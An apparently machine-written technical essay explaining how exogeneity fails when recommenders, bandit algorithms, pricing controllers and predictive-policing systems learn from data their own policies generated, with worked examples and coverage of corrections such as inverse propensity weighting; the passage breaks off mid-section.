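# How exogeneity fails when a system learns from data its own policy produced

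## Exogeneity, and what changes when a system produces its own data

In econometrics, the statistics of economic data, an input to a model is exogenous if it is unrelated to the error term, the part of the outcome that the model's inputs do not account for, and endogenous if it is related. Most methods of learning from data assume some version of exogeneity. The assumption is easiest to defend when whoever sets the inputs ignores the outcomes, as in a field trial that assigns fertiliser at random. Many software systems, by contrast, now choose the inputs themselves, record the outcomes, and learn from that record.

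A video site's recommender is an everyday example. When a user opens the page, the system picks an item to show, then records the item and whether the user clicked it. The site later retrains the system on these records, so tomorrow's items depend on today's clicks. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) starts from a platform of this kind, where each content provider's engagement data depend on how much exposure the algorithm gave that provider, and that exposure depends on how earlier users responded.

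Machine learning has its own terms for the parts of this loop. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in a given situation; a random policy gives each action a probability. The reward is the number the system records afterwards, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. The logging policy is the policy that was running when the system recorded the data. A bandit is a repeated choice among options ("arms", after the levers of slot machines) in which the system sees only the chosen option's reward. A Markov decision process adds a state that actions can alter. In state s the system takes action a, earns a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The usual aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2021) gives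 the example of a food-delivery platform whose state is its number of monthly active users and whose action is the strength of the bonuses it pays its riders.

### Why correlation with the error matters

Let x be the input that the system sets and y the outcome, both measured from their averages, and suppose that

y = θx + ε,

where θ is the effect of the input and ε the error term. Least squares picks the slope that makes the sum of squared misses as small as possible, and that slope is Σxy / Σx². Put θx + ε in place of y and the slope becomes θ + Σxε / Σx². As the record grows, the two sums, each divided by the number of observations, settle at a covariance and a variance, and the estimate settles at

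θ + Cov(x, ε) / Var(x).

If the input is unrelated to the error, the fraction is zero and the estimate converges on the true value. Otherwise it converges on a wrong value, and more data make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The fraction also equals the correlation of x and ε times the ratio of their standard deviations, sd(ε)/sd(x). So for a given correlation and sd(ε), the estimate is further off when the policy varies its input less.

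In an invented example, the video site has two items, A and B, and equal numbers of keen and casual users. Keen users click A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.7. Casual users click A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3, so B is better by 0.1 for both groups. The site's policy uses a signal that separates the groups, perhaps time since the last visit, to show A to 90 per cent of keen users and 10 per cent of casual ones. The log records the item shown and whether the user clicked it, but not the signal.

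In that log, A has a click rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and B has a click rate of 0.34. With x = 1 for A and x = 0 for B, least squares estimates the effect as +0.22, but the true effect is −0.1. The formula accounts for the whole gap of 0.32. For either item, keen users' click rate is 0.2 above the average user's and casual users' is 0.2 below it, so the covariance between x and the error is 0.08. The variance of x is 0.25, so the bias is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32.

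If the log had kept the signal, regressing clicks on both item and signal would have recovered −0.1. Other corrections use the policy's probability of showing each item (the propensity), or an instrument, which is a variable that affects which item is shown but is unrelated to the error.

The +0.22 figure is still the right one for forecasting clicks from the item shown while the same policy keeps running, but not for predicting what would happen if the site showed A in place of B. Pollock's *Weak Exogeneity* separates structural regression equations, whose parameters should stay the same when the circumstances that generate the inputs change, from purely statistical ones, whose prediction errors are uncorrelated with the inputs by construction.

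### Strict and sequential exogeneity

So far the policy has stood still. Once the system learns, the order of events matters, and there are two versions of exogeneity to keep apart. With rounds numbered t = 1, …, T, strict exogeneity is the condition

E[εₜ | x₁, …, x_T] = 0,

so that the inputs at all dates, future ones included, give no clue to the error at date t. Sequential exogeneity is the milder condition

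E[εₜ | xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …] = 0,

which covers current and past inputs only and leaves past errors free to influence later inputs. Mikusheva and Sølvsten (2023), in *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity*, consider strict exogeneity seldom plausible in economic time series, because outcomes feed back into later inputs. They call the sequential condition "weak exogeneity", a name that other econometricians give to something different.

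A system that picks its actions from past rewards violates strict exogeneity by construction. Suppose the site tries out a new item whose true click rate is 0.5. If the first user clicks, the site shows the item to a second user; if not, it drops the item and leaves the slot empty. The error in the first round is +0.5 after a click and −0.5 after no click, which averages to zero. But if the item appears twice in the log, the first error must have been +0.5. The site's rule creates this link between the later input and the earlier error, whatever the users are like. The second user's chance of clicking the item is 0.5 regardless of what the first user did, so the second error still averages zero given everything that came before, and sequential exogeneity holds in both rounds.

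Economists know the same structure from farm markets. In the cobweb model that Pollock uses, this season's price depends on this season's quantity, pₜ = βqₜ + εₜ, and farmers decide how much to grow based on last season's price, qₜ = πpₜ₋₁ + νₜ. The quantity is unrelated to the current price shock because farmers planted before the shock arrived. Next season's quantity is related to that shock, and their covariance is π times the shock's variance. Pollock therefore calls quantity "predetermined" and reserves "strictly exogenous" for a market in which producers ignore prices. A recommender's choices could likewise be strictly exogenous if they didn't depend on clicks, but then it would not be a learning system.

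Much of bandit theory does without the strict condition. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) derives error bounds for linear bandits by assuming that the noise has mean zero given the past and has thin tails, which "allows any sequential generation of the covariates". Ying, Khamaru and Zhang (2023), in *Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations*, start from a similar set-up, in which the input may be any function of earlier data plus some extra randomness. Summarising older work, they report that least squares still converges on the truth under a mild condition on how much the inputs vary, but its errors may not follow the bell-shaped distribution on which ordinary confidence intervals rely. Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, go further, stating that the distortions can persist even with infinite data.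 The two statements are compatible because an estimate can converge on the truth while its error, measured in standard errors, stays lopsided.

With many inputs, even convergence is in doubt. Mikusheva and Sølvsten study the mildest kind of feedback, in which the error at one date shifts the inputs at the next date and no later. To isolate the effect of one input, least squares first subtracts whatever the other inputs predict about it, using all dates at once. The remainder at date t then contains pieces of the input from date t + 1, which carry the error from date t, so the subtraction makes an input related to its own error even if it wasn't before. The bias grows with the number of inputs and with how well each period's inputs predict the next period's. In simulations on American macroeconomic series of 200 quarters, the bias along the direction of the feedback was half a standard deviation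 in a typical regression with 25 inputs and about one standard deviation with 50. These sizes do not carry over to recommenders, few of which have only four data points per input, but the same mechanism could operate wherever there are many inputs relative to the number of data points.

### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

Another family of definitions does not use error terms. In *Exogeneity*, Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979) objected that many existing definitions referred to disturbances from relations with unknown parameters, where a lack of correlation may be a testable hypothesis or may hold by construction. They proposed to call a variable exogenous for a given purpose if an analyst can take it as given without losing relevant information. The terms weak, strong and super exogeneity come from the mature version, published under the same title in *Econometrica* in 1983.

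The starting point is a factorisation. The joint distribution of outcome and input splits into two parts,

f(y, x) = f(y | x; λ₁) · f(x; λ₂),

and in a time series each part may also depend on the past. For the recommender, the factor with λ₁ describes how users respond to items, and the factor with λ₂ describes how items get chosen, which is to say the policy. The input is weakly exogenous if the quantities of interest depend on λ₁ alone and if λ₁ and λ₂ can vary freely of each other. The analyst may then ignore how the input came about.

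A bandit's action meets this condition. Its probabilities follow from past data and the designer's code and contain no unknown click rate, so the policy's factor adds no information about users beyond what the record already gives. An action can therefore be weakly exogenous even though it fails strict exogeneity. Weak exogeneity always depends on what is being estimated, though. In the log with the missing signal, the item shown is weakly exogenous for the click rates 0.56 and 0.34, but not for the effect of −0.1, which those two rates do not determine. In Pollock's cobweb, quantity is no longer weakly exogenous if the market is assumed to be stable. Stability requires β times π to stay below one in absolute value, so knowing how farmers react narrows the range of possible demand slopes.

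Strong exogeneity adds the condition that past outcomes do not help predict later inputs once past inputs are known. Economists call this the absence of Granger causality from outcome to input. The condition matters for forecasts several steps ahead, because a forecaster who fixes future inputs in advance needs to know that intervening outcomes will not change them. A learning system violates this condition by design, because it uses past outcomes to choose later inputs.

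Christopher Sims showed that, for linear prediction, the absence of Granger causality is equivalent to strict exogeneity. Chamberlain (1981), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, showed that this equivalence fails for more general forms of dependence. For example, if y₁ and y₂ are two fair coin tosses, scored +1 or −1, and a later input is their product, x₃ = y₁y₂, then each toss is independent of x₃, but the two together determine it. An auditor who compares past rewards one at a time with later actions could miss such a policy.

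Super exogeneity is the most demanding of the three and the most relevant to policy changes. It adds to weak exogeneity the requirement that λ₁ stays the same when someone changes λ₂. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, use different symbols to write this as ∂λ₁/∂λ₂ = 0 for every change within a stated class of interventions, and they add that no real process is invariant to every possible change. The video site's log fails this requirement because the same regression of clicks on items moves from +0.22 to −0.1 if the site replaces its policy with a coin toss. With the signal included, the regression gives −0.1 under both policies, so long as users behave as before. If users adapt to the new policy, even that relation can shift. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, and machine-learning researchers study it as performative prediction.

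Econometricians in the tradition of David Hendry use exogeneity to decide whether an equation estimated under one regime can guide a decision that would change the regime. For example, a central bank that plans to set interest rates by a new rule would like to know whether its equation for money demand will still hold under that rule. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) applies all three versions of exogeneity to econometric models used in policy analysis, with British money demand as the illustration.

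Hendry and Santos test for super exogeneity in two steps. They look for dates at which the process generating the input jumped, then check whether the equation for the outcome also changes at those dates, which it should not if super exogeneity holds.

Some changes are very hard to detect this way. In one simulation, Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient of a two-variable system for the last quarter of the sample but kept the long-run averages the same. A Chow test, which checks whether an equation's coefficients match before and after a given date, rejected constancy at the 1 per cent level in under 13 per cent of runs. When they shifted only the intercepts, by five standard deviations for a single period, the test rejected constancy in almost every run. An engineer who replaces a recommender's policy and sees no break in the click model therefore learns little if the replacement did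 not change the averages.

### Pearl's objection

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal inference, thinks the definitions are fundamentally ambiguous. In *Exogeneity Revisited* (2010), an unfinished draft, he recalls asking many econometricians what one could conclude from learning that a variable is super exogenous, and how one would decide whether it is, given a complete model with every parameter known. Some replied that the 1983 paper was ambiguous and that the concept no longer played a role in the field. Others called the paper one of the most important in econometrics and said that an answer would take volumes.

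Pearl traces the trouble to the phrase that the parameters of the conditional model are invariant to changes in the distribution of the input. "Conditional model" could mean the conditional distribution, the distribution after an intervention, or the structural equation, each of which carries different information. The phrase also leaves unclear what counts as a parameter, and whether "changes" means only outside interventions or also new observations.

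Notation can settle the matter either way. Describe two yes-or-no variables by the probabilities of their four combinations, and every parameter of P(y | x) also appears in P(x), so that no variable could ever be exogenous. Describe the same distribution by P(x = 1) and two conditional probabilities, and the overlap vanishes, so that every variable is. Pearl would replace the whole apparatus with one equation:

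P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

Here do(x) means that someone sets x from outside. The input is exogenous if outcomes have the same distribution when x is set this way as when x appears in the record. This definition does not involve parameters. On the video site, the recorded click rate of A is 0.56, but it would be 0.4 if the site showed A to everyone, so the item is endogenous.

The complaint about notation applies most strongly to a textbook paraphrase that Pearl quotes, in which the parameters of one distribution must not appear in the other. The original definition, as Pollock restates it, requires a factorisation with freely varying parameters and a stated quantity of interest, and Pearl's second description supplies the factorisation. It is harder to answer his deeper objection, that the joint distribution of items and clicks does not determine what would happen if someone set the item.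 The same log, with rates of 0.56 and 0.34, could come from a site with one kind of user where A really was better by 0.22, so some knowledge of how the policy chose has to come from outside the log.

Pearl's equation does not make the older concepts redundant. It covers one intervention, holding x at a value, while the Hendry tradition is concerned with changes of rule, and many past changes are available to check an equation against. Pearl's equation also does not cover the bias that past luck introduces. The trial of the new item passes Pearl's test in each round, since the second user's chance of a click is the same whether the site's rule or an experimenter shows them the item. Yet the item's recorded click rate is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so over many repetitions it averages 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5.

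### Evaluating a policy and evaluating its actions

None of this prevents a system from learning how well its own policy does by its own measure. Suppose a policy π stays fixed for T rounds and the system records every reward R₁, …, R_T. The expected value of their average is

(1/T) Σ E_π[Rₜ],

and that is, by definition, the expected recorded reward per round when π runs for T rounds from the same starting point. The average is an unbiased estimate of it, and the proof needs no assumption about error terms. The data come from the very process that the question is about. Machine learning calls such data on-policy. On the video site, half the displays are of A and half are of B, the recorded average is 0.45, and 0.45 is what the policy earns, missing signal or no missing signal.

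The guarantee covers only the same users and the same starting conditions, and in a Markov decision process a month of data after a launch may not resemble the long run. But the guarantee extends to learning systems if we treat the entire learning procedure as the policy. The trial of the new item collects 0.75 clicks on average over its two rounds, which is exactly the trial's value. The error is in the estimate of the item's click rate, which averages 0.375 when the true rate is 0.5.

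Judgements about other policies go wrong along with judgements about single actions. From the log, always showing A looks as if it would earn 0.56 and always showing B 0.34, but they would actually earn 0.40 and 0.50. A site that acted on its log would switch to A and drop from 0.45 to 0.40, when switching to B would have raised it to 0.50. If the logging policy had never shown B, the log would hold no evidence about B. It would lack what statisticians call overlap, which requires the logging policy to have had some chance of taking every action one wants to evaluate.

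It may also be impossible to recover the true reward from the recorded one. Li and colleagues write the recorded reward as Rₜ = r(Sₜ, Aₜ) + εₜ, where r is the true reward, which the platform cares about, Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at date t, and εₜ is the error. The average recorded reward then equals the average true reward plus the average error, and a larger sample does not separate them. For example, riders on strong bonuses may press customers for good ratings. The platform's sample average under that bonus scheme is still an unbiased estimate of the average rating, but it overstates customer satisfaction.

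A system's own actions can spoil these wider inferences in several different ways. Chance in past outcomes can affect what the system tries next, so an option with unlucky results gets fewer chances to recover. The error in the measured reward can depend on the action, so the system learns to favour actions that inflate the measurement. Estimates that a method treats as independent, such as a policy and the evaluator that grades it, can share errors because they were learned from the same data. People can also change their behaviour in response to the system, so the relation it learned no longer holds once the system acts on it.

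## Errors that arise when past results decide what is tried next

The video site's trial of a new item produced a click rate that was too low on average, although the site counted every click correctly. The same thing happens when two arms compete for three pulls. Each arm pays 1 or 0 with probability one half. The system pulls each arm once and gives the third pull to the arm with the better result, tossing a coin if the results are equal. An analyst then uses the first arm's average reward to estimate what that arm pays. The first two pulls can turn out in four equally likely ways:

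| First arm's result | Second arm's result | Chance that the first arm gets the third pull | First arm's final average, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.4375, although the arm's true mean reward is 0.5. Another pull moves the arm's average halfway to 0.5 in expectation, from 1 down to 0.75 or from 0 up to 0.25. But the arm is pulled again with probability 0.75 after a 1 and only 0.25 after a 0. Further pulls therefore reduce overestimates more often than underestimates, and an underestimate that stops the sampling stays in the record.

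Sequential exogeneity holds here too, so an arm's expected total reward is still its true mean times its expected number of pulls. The first arm gets 1.5 pulls and earns 0.75 on average, and 0.75 / 1.5 is 0.5, its true mean. A company that ran this experiment a thousand times and divided the arm's total rewards by its total pulls would get about 0.5. Averaging the thousand per-run averages would instead give about 0.4375, because a run with one pull then counts as much as a run with two.

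The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let N be the number of times the system pulls an arm, M the arm's average reward in the record and μ its true mean. The arm's total reward is N × M, and under sequential exogeneity its expected value is μE[N]. Subtracting E[N]E[M] from both sides and rearranging gives

E[M] − μ = −Cov(M, N) / E[N].

In the example the covariance is 0.09375 and E[N] is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves the formula for any sampling rule, including experiments whose stopping time depends on the data.

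### Which way the bias goes

An arm's average result is biased downward when better results lead the system to pull that arm more often. Nie, Tian and colleagues proved this for a fixed arm at a fixed time in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017), under two conditions. First, if the system would pull an arm with a given average, it must also pull that arm if its average were higher and everything else were the same. Second, when the system doesn't pull an arm, that arm's results must not affect which other arm it pulls. With only two arms, the first condition is enough. The theorem covers the greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far, and the ε-greedy rule, which does the same but picks an arm at random with a small probability ε. The only assumption about the rewards is that they have a mean.

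The size of the bias depends on how strongly an arm's luck affects its future. In the three-pull design it is

−½ μ(1 − μ) × (chance of a further pull after a 1 − chance of a further pull after a 0).

Small design choices can greatly change the second factor. In Nie and colleagues' version of the example, all ties go to the first arm. If both arms have a mean reward of 0.9, their formulas give a bias of −0.0405 for the first arm and −0.0045 for the second. The arms are identical, so this ninefold difference comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

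Shin and colleagues consider the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners, because few people fix the arm and the time before they read a log. They distinguish three ways that data can affect an experiment. Sampling promising arms more often biases their averages downward, while stopping when results look good and selecting the best-looking arm afterwards both bias averages upward. For example, if an experimenter alternates between two arms that each return 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and stops at the first 1 from the first arm, that arm's average is one divided by its number of pulls. The expected value of that average is 0.69, compared with a true mean of 0.5.

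The three-pull example can produce both downward and upward bias from the same data. If the analyst names an arm in advance, its expected average is 0.4375. If the analyst instead reports whichever arm has the higher average at the end, the expected figure is 0.6875. Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias is always upward for lil' UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best arm, stops by itself and reports the arm it pulled most. A team that deploys the winner of such a test should therefore expect it to do somewhat worse than it did in the test. Both papers prove the direction of the bias and also include simulations.

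### How large the bias is

For one family of algorithms there is now a formula for the size. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm gives each arm an index,

index = average reward so far + f / √n,

where n is the number of pulls the arm has had, and it always pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for arms with short records. In UCB1, the standard version, f is √(2 log t) at round t, so even a neglected arm's index eventually rises high enough for another try.

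The algorithm always pulls the arm with the highest index, so the indices stay nearly level, which determines how strongly luck affects the number of pulls. Let σ be the standard deviation of an arm's reward. If luck raises the arm's average by one standard error, σ/√n, the bonus must fall by the same amount to keep the index level with the others. Raising n by Δn lowers the bonus by about fΔn / (2n^{3/2}), so Δn / n must be about 2σ/f. The lucky arm's pulls rise by that fraction, and an equally unlucky arm's pulls fall by it. The covariance formula then gives a bias of about −(σ/√n) × (2σ/f), or −2σ² / (f√n).

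Wang and colleagues prove that this is the leading term in long experiments, up to a factor c. They also derive the expected Z-statistic, which measures the error in standard errors:

E[Z] ≈ −cσ / f.

c is 1 for an arm worse than the best, 1 − 1/m for one of m arms tied for best, and zero for a single best arm, whose bias is therefore of a smaller order. Under UCB1, the standardised bias of every arm except a single best one shrinks only as 1/√(log T) over T rounds, so halving the bias that remains after a thousand rounds would take a trillion rounds.

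A larger f would reduce the bias faster but would also reduce the reward. Regret is the expected reward that an algorithm loses compared with always pulling the best arm. An arm that is worse than the best by Δ keeps getting pulled until its bonus has shrunk to about Δ, which takes f²/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the total from that arm is about f²/Δ. Since regret grows in proportion to f² and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/f, E[Z] times the square root of the regret tends to a constant, and halving the bias within this family means quadrupling the regret.

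Relative to sample size, the bias is worst for arms tied for best. At any given horizon, an inferior arm's standardised bias has the larger coefficient, 1 against 1 − 1/m. But an inferior arm has few observations, so its estimate is already imprecise, and its bias is of the order of the standard error squared. Tied best arms share nearly all the rounds, and a little luck moves many pulls from one to another. With half a million observations of such an arm, an analyst would expect ordinary statistics to work, but under UCB1 the bias would still be a noticeable fraction of the standard error. A single best arm avoids this problem because it gets nearly all the pulls regardless of luck.

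How much this matters depends on how widely the rewards vary. For three tied arms with a standard deviation of 0.99, Wang and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test for a lower mean, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, has a true rate of 6.8 per cent after a thousand rounds of UCB1 and 6.6 per cent after ten thousand. In a two-sided test, the errors in the two tails cancel to leading order. These numbers come from the leading term of the formula, not from simulation. For clicks, where the standard deviation is at most 0.5, the same formula gives an expected Z-statistic of about −0.07 for two tied items after a thousand rounds. Few product teams would notice a shift of that size. Corrections that divide by the probability of each choice do not help here, because UCB1 makes every choice with probability 0 or 1.

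### Mistakes that never get tested

Under UCB1, each arm's average converges to its true mean because the algorithm never permanently stops sampling an arm. If the exploration bonus f is zero, the algorithm becomes the greedy rule, which can abandon the best arm permanently. In simulations with three arms, Nie and colleagues found that the bias in the best arm's average quickly approached zero under lil' UCB but levelled off below zero under the greedy rule. In some runs the greedy rule had settled on a worse arm, which can only happen if the best arm's past results were low by chance.

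An invented example shows how often this can happen. A video site has an item with a known click rate of 0.5 and a new item with a true rate of 0.6. It shows the new item until that item's average falls below 0.5, then returns to the old one for good. The new item is out as soon as non-clicks outnumber clicks. Call the probability of this h. A first non-click, with probability 0.4, ends the trial at once. After a first click the item is one step further from the exit, so it has to lose two steps, each with probability h. Hence

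h = 0.4 + 0.6h²,

and the solution that applies is h = 2/3. The site throws away the better item in two runs out of three, and its log then shows an item with an average below 0.5, which looks like a sound reason for dropping it.

When a policy overrates an option, the data it goes on to collect can correct the mistake. If the new item's true rate is 0.4, the site may overrate it after a few early clicks, but it then keeps showing the item, and the further data eventually reveal the lower rate. The site drops this item with probability 1, after five displays on average. This correction requires the policy to keep choosing the option and to measure its rewards correctly. If the measurement error depends on the action, a wrong belief can lead the policy to collect data that confirm it, which is called self-fulfilling bias. Reinforcement learning with neural networks relies partly on the same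 kind of correction for its value estimates.

Jerker Denrell and James March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) describes this asymmetry in organisations and calls it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March argue that learners who repeat whatever has succeeded become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk. The site's rule has the same bias. A new item with a click rate of exactly 0.5 is as good as the old one, but its observed average will eventually dip below 0.5, and the site will then drop it. An observer might conclude that the site prefers safe items.

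According to Denrell and March, slower adaptation and less reliable memory reduce the effect but also keep the learner with poor options longer. Suppose the site credits every new item with ten imaginary clicks. The chance of losing the item with rate 0.6 falls from two thirds to (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2 per cent, but an item with rate 0.4 now stays for 55 displays on average instead of five.

Rothschild showed in 1974 that a decision-maker who discounts future rewards and plans optimally still has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm, because at some point the expected gain from another test is smaller than the reward given up to run it. This is called incomplete learning, and some of it may be worth accepting. However, a policy that is optimal for the decision-maker can be bad for anyone who later uses the log for another purpose.

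Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, study a later user who wants to find a good policy from a finished log. If the minimum probability of trying each action falls faster than 1/t, then in the worst case the user's regret does not approach zero as the log grows, because an action may be tried too few times. With a minimum probability of 1/t² at round t, each action is guaranteed fewer than two expected tries over all time. With 1/√t, it is guaranteed about 2,000 in the first million rounds.

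### Greedy control and pricing

Engineers and economists encountered the same problem with continuous inputs, such as a dosage or a price. Suppose the outcome is y = α + βx + ε, with α and β unknown, and a controller sets the input x to keep y near a target. Each period, the controller fits a line to all past data by least squares, then picks the input at which the line hits the target. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence because the controller acts as if the estimates were certain.

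Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated this rule and found that it converged on the right value. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved the conjecture that it always does. In their counterexample, the inputs can converge to the edge of the permitted range when the right input lies elsewhere. Repeated observations at one input give a precise estimate of the outcome there but little information about the slope, so the controller may never collect the data needed to correct its choice. Convergence in simulations is therefore weak evidence that a greedy learner will converge on the right value.

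Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show that in their models the estimates converge with positive probability to an uninformative fixed point even though the input can range freely, so the edge of the range is not to blame. An uninformative fixed point is an estimate that reproduces itself when the decision-maker acts on it and re-estimates from the resulting data.

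A hypothetical seller knows that an average of 100 customers per period buy at a price of $10, but not how many customers, b, each dollar of price change would gain or lose. Expected sales at price p are 100 − b(p − 10), and the price that maximizes revenue is 5 + 50/b. If the seller estimates b at 10, the best price appears to be $10. If b is really 20, the best price is $7.50, which would bring in $1,125 per period instead of $1,000. But expected sales at $10 are 100 whatever b is, so new data collected at that price do not contradict the estimate.

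The seller can end up at $10 without starting there. A sale affects the least-squares estimate of b in proportion to the distance between its price and $10, so each new sale can change the estimate less as the price approaches $10. Keskin and Zeevi also cite den Boer and Zwart, who in 2014 proved a similar failure for sellers who set prices from their current estimates. In control engineering, *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* says it is well known that least squares can settle on a false model even when the true model is known to be one of a finite list.

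The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the seller deliberately charges a different price now and then, often enough that the variation in prices keeps accumulating. Keskin and Zeevi show that a changing market is often no substitute for this. Fluctuations in the true b do not rule out incomplete learning, because at $10 the seller's sales are the same whatever the value of b. Learning resumes only if the true value drifts away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. They also prove that a seller who bases the estimate only on a suitably chosen window of recent data avoids incomplete learning without forced experiments. This agrees with Denrell and March's view that imperfect memory protects a learner.

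### Predictive policing as an urn

The systems in the examples so far estimate a rate. Some systems instead use raw counts, which also depend on how often the system looked. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this case using an urn model.

In one model, a police department has one officer and two regions, A and B, and aims to divide patrols in proportion to crime. An urn represents its records, with a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. The officer discovers an incident with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B, and if so, the department adds a ball of that region's colour. The model assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate, that the department keeps only counts and,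 initially, that residents report nothing.

If the two regions have equal crime rates, the share of red balls converges to a random number whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it starts with 80 red and 20 black, the share settles around 80 per cent, give or take about 4 points, so the historical imbalance in the record is close to permanent and the department never learns that the crime rates are equal.

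When crime rates differ, the share of patrols going to the region with more crime converges to 1. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. The theorem describes the limit, which can be very far off. Each region's crime count grows in proportion to both its rate and its current share of patrols, so, ignoring chance, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's. Starting from equal counts, B's records would outnumber A's by nine to one only after A's count had multiplied by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. When rates are this close, the starting record would matter far more in practice than the eventual shift of all patrols to B.

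Whether the limit is a failure also depends on the department's aim. If the department wants to discover as many incidents as possible, it should send the officer to B every day, and a good bandit algorithm would do nearly that. The limit is wrong for a department that wants to patrol in proportion to crime, or that uses its records to judge where crime happens.

Ensign and colleagues correct this distortion by discarding some of the records. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new ball only if the second has the other region's colour. If a share s of patrols goes to A, and patrols find incidents at rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance of adding a red ball for A is s × λ_A × (1 − s), and the chance of adding a black ball for B is (1 − s) × λ_B × s. The shares cancel, so the expected additions are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols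 go to A, and the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. Patrols then find 90 incidents in A and 11 in B. The department keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, or 9 and 9.9 on average, so it discards more than 80 of its 101 records. Weighting each record by the inverse of its region's share of patrols corrects the same distortion without discarding any.

Reports from residents reduce the problem because they come from both regions wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run share of patrols for a mix of reports and discoveries. For the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, their estimates of daily drug use imply that 56.7 per cent of patrols should go to the first. With equal weight on reports and discoveries, their formula gives about 60 per cent. For the first area and a randomly chosen one, it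 gives about 66 per cent when the estimates imply 61. These errors are much smaller than a complete runaway, but the results assume that residents report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, so adding reports may not correct the problem.

The results for realistic systems come from simulation. PredPol, a commercial product, gives more weight to recent incidents and trains on a limited window of data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by removing each ball with a probability of 1 per cent per round, though they know of no proof for this version. Using discoveries alone, the simulated urn sent all patrols to the area with the most crime. Limited memory, which helps Keskin and Zeevi's seller, did not help here, because recent counts depend on patrols just as old ones do. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's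 prediction method for 300 simulated years on Oakland data. Its allocations swung widely from run to run without the repair, but fluctuated around the right shares once the repair was added. The crime in these runs was generated from estimates of drug use, so they show how the method responds to feedback but not how much feedback has distorted policing in any actual city.

### Selective labels

In bail and lending, the decision determines whether an outcome exists. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ensign and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where a firm observes performance only for the people it hired.

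A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves can face the greedy site's problem in a harsher form. If the model underrates a group and the bank rejects everyone in it, the bank will never get the repayment data that could correct the model. Human decision-makers add a second distortion, which can make a model overrate applicants instead. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in a bank's files. A loan officer interviews them and finds 50 convincing. Of those 50, 90 per cent would repay, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. The officer lends only to the convincing applicants and does not record the impressions from the interviews, so a model trained on the bank's loans will predict 90 per cent repayment for everyone with this file. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to all 100, only 70 per cent will repay.

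The officer's unrecorded impression is like the signal missing from the video site's log, so more loans by the same officer would not reveal the error. Neither would a test on held-out loans, because those went through the same interviews. A claim that an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges has the same problem. If the algorithm would detain someone whom the judge released, the record contains an outcome to check against. But it contains no outcome for someone whom the judge detained and the algorithm would release, and the judge may have detained that person for a reason that the file omits.

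To obtain the missing outcomes, the bank could lend to a random tenth of the applicants whom the officer turned down. It would make five more loans, of which two or three would be repaid on average. Counting each of these loans ten times, to represent all the refused applicants, brings the estimate back to 70 per cent. A bank can treat the extra defaults as the cost of information. A court can hardly release defendants at random, so researchers look for randomness that already exists, such as the assignment of similar cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Even then, there is no overlap for defendants whom every judge would detain, so any estimate of how they would behave on release has to rest on assumptions.

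## Correcting the record with known action probabilities

Counting each of the bank's random loans ten times is a simple example of inverse propensity weighting, which divides every recorded outcome by the probability of the action that produced it. A bank can usually only guess how likely its loan officers were to make each decision, but the exact probabilities are available when a recommender picks items with a random number generator. If the site stores those probabilities, an analyst can later use the log to evaluate policies that the site never ran.

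### Inverse propensity weighting

Take one user and one item, a. Let Y(a) be the reward if the site shows a to this user, and let e be the logging policy's probability of doing so. The analyst gives the user a score of Y(a)/e if the site showed a, and a score of zero if it showed anything else. The expected score is

e × Y(a)/e + (1 − e) × 0 = Y(a).

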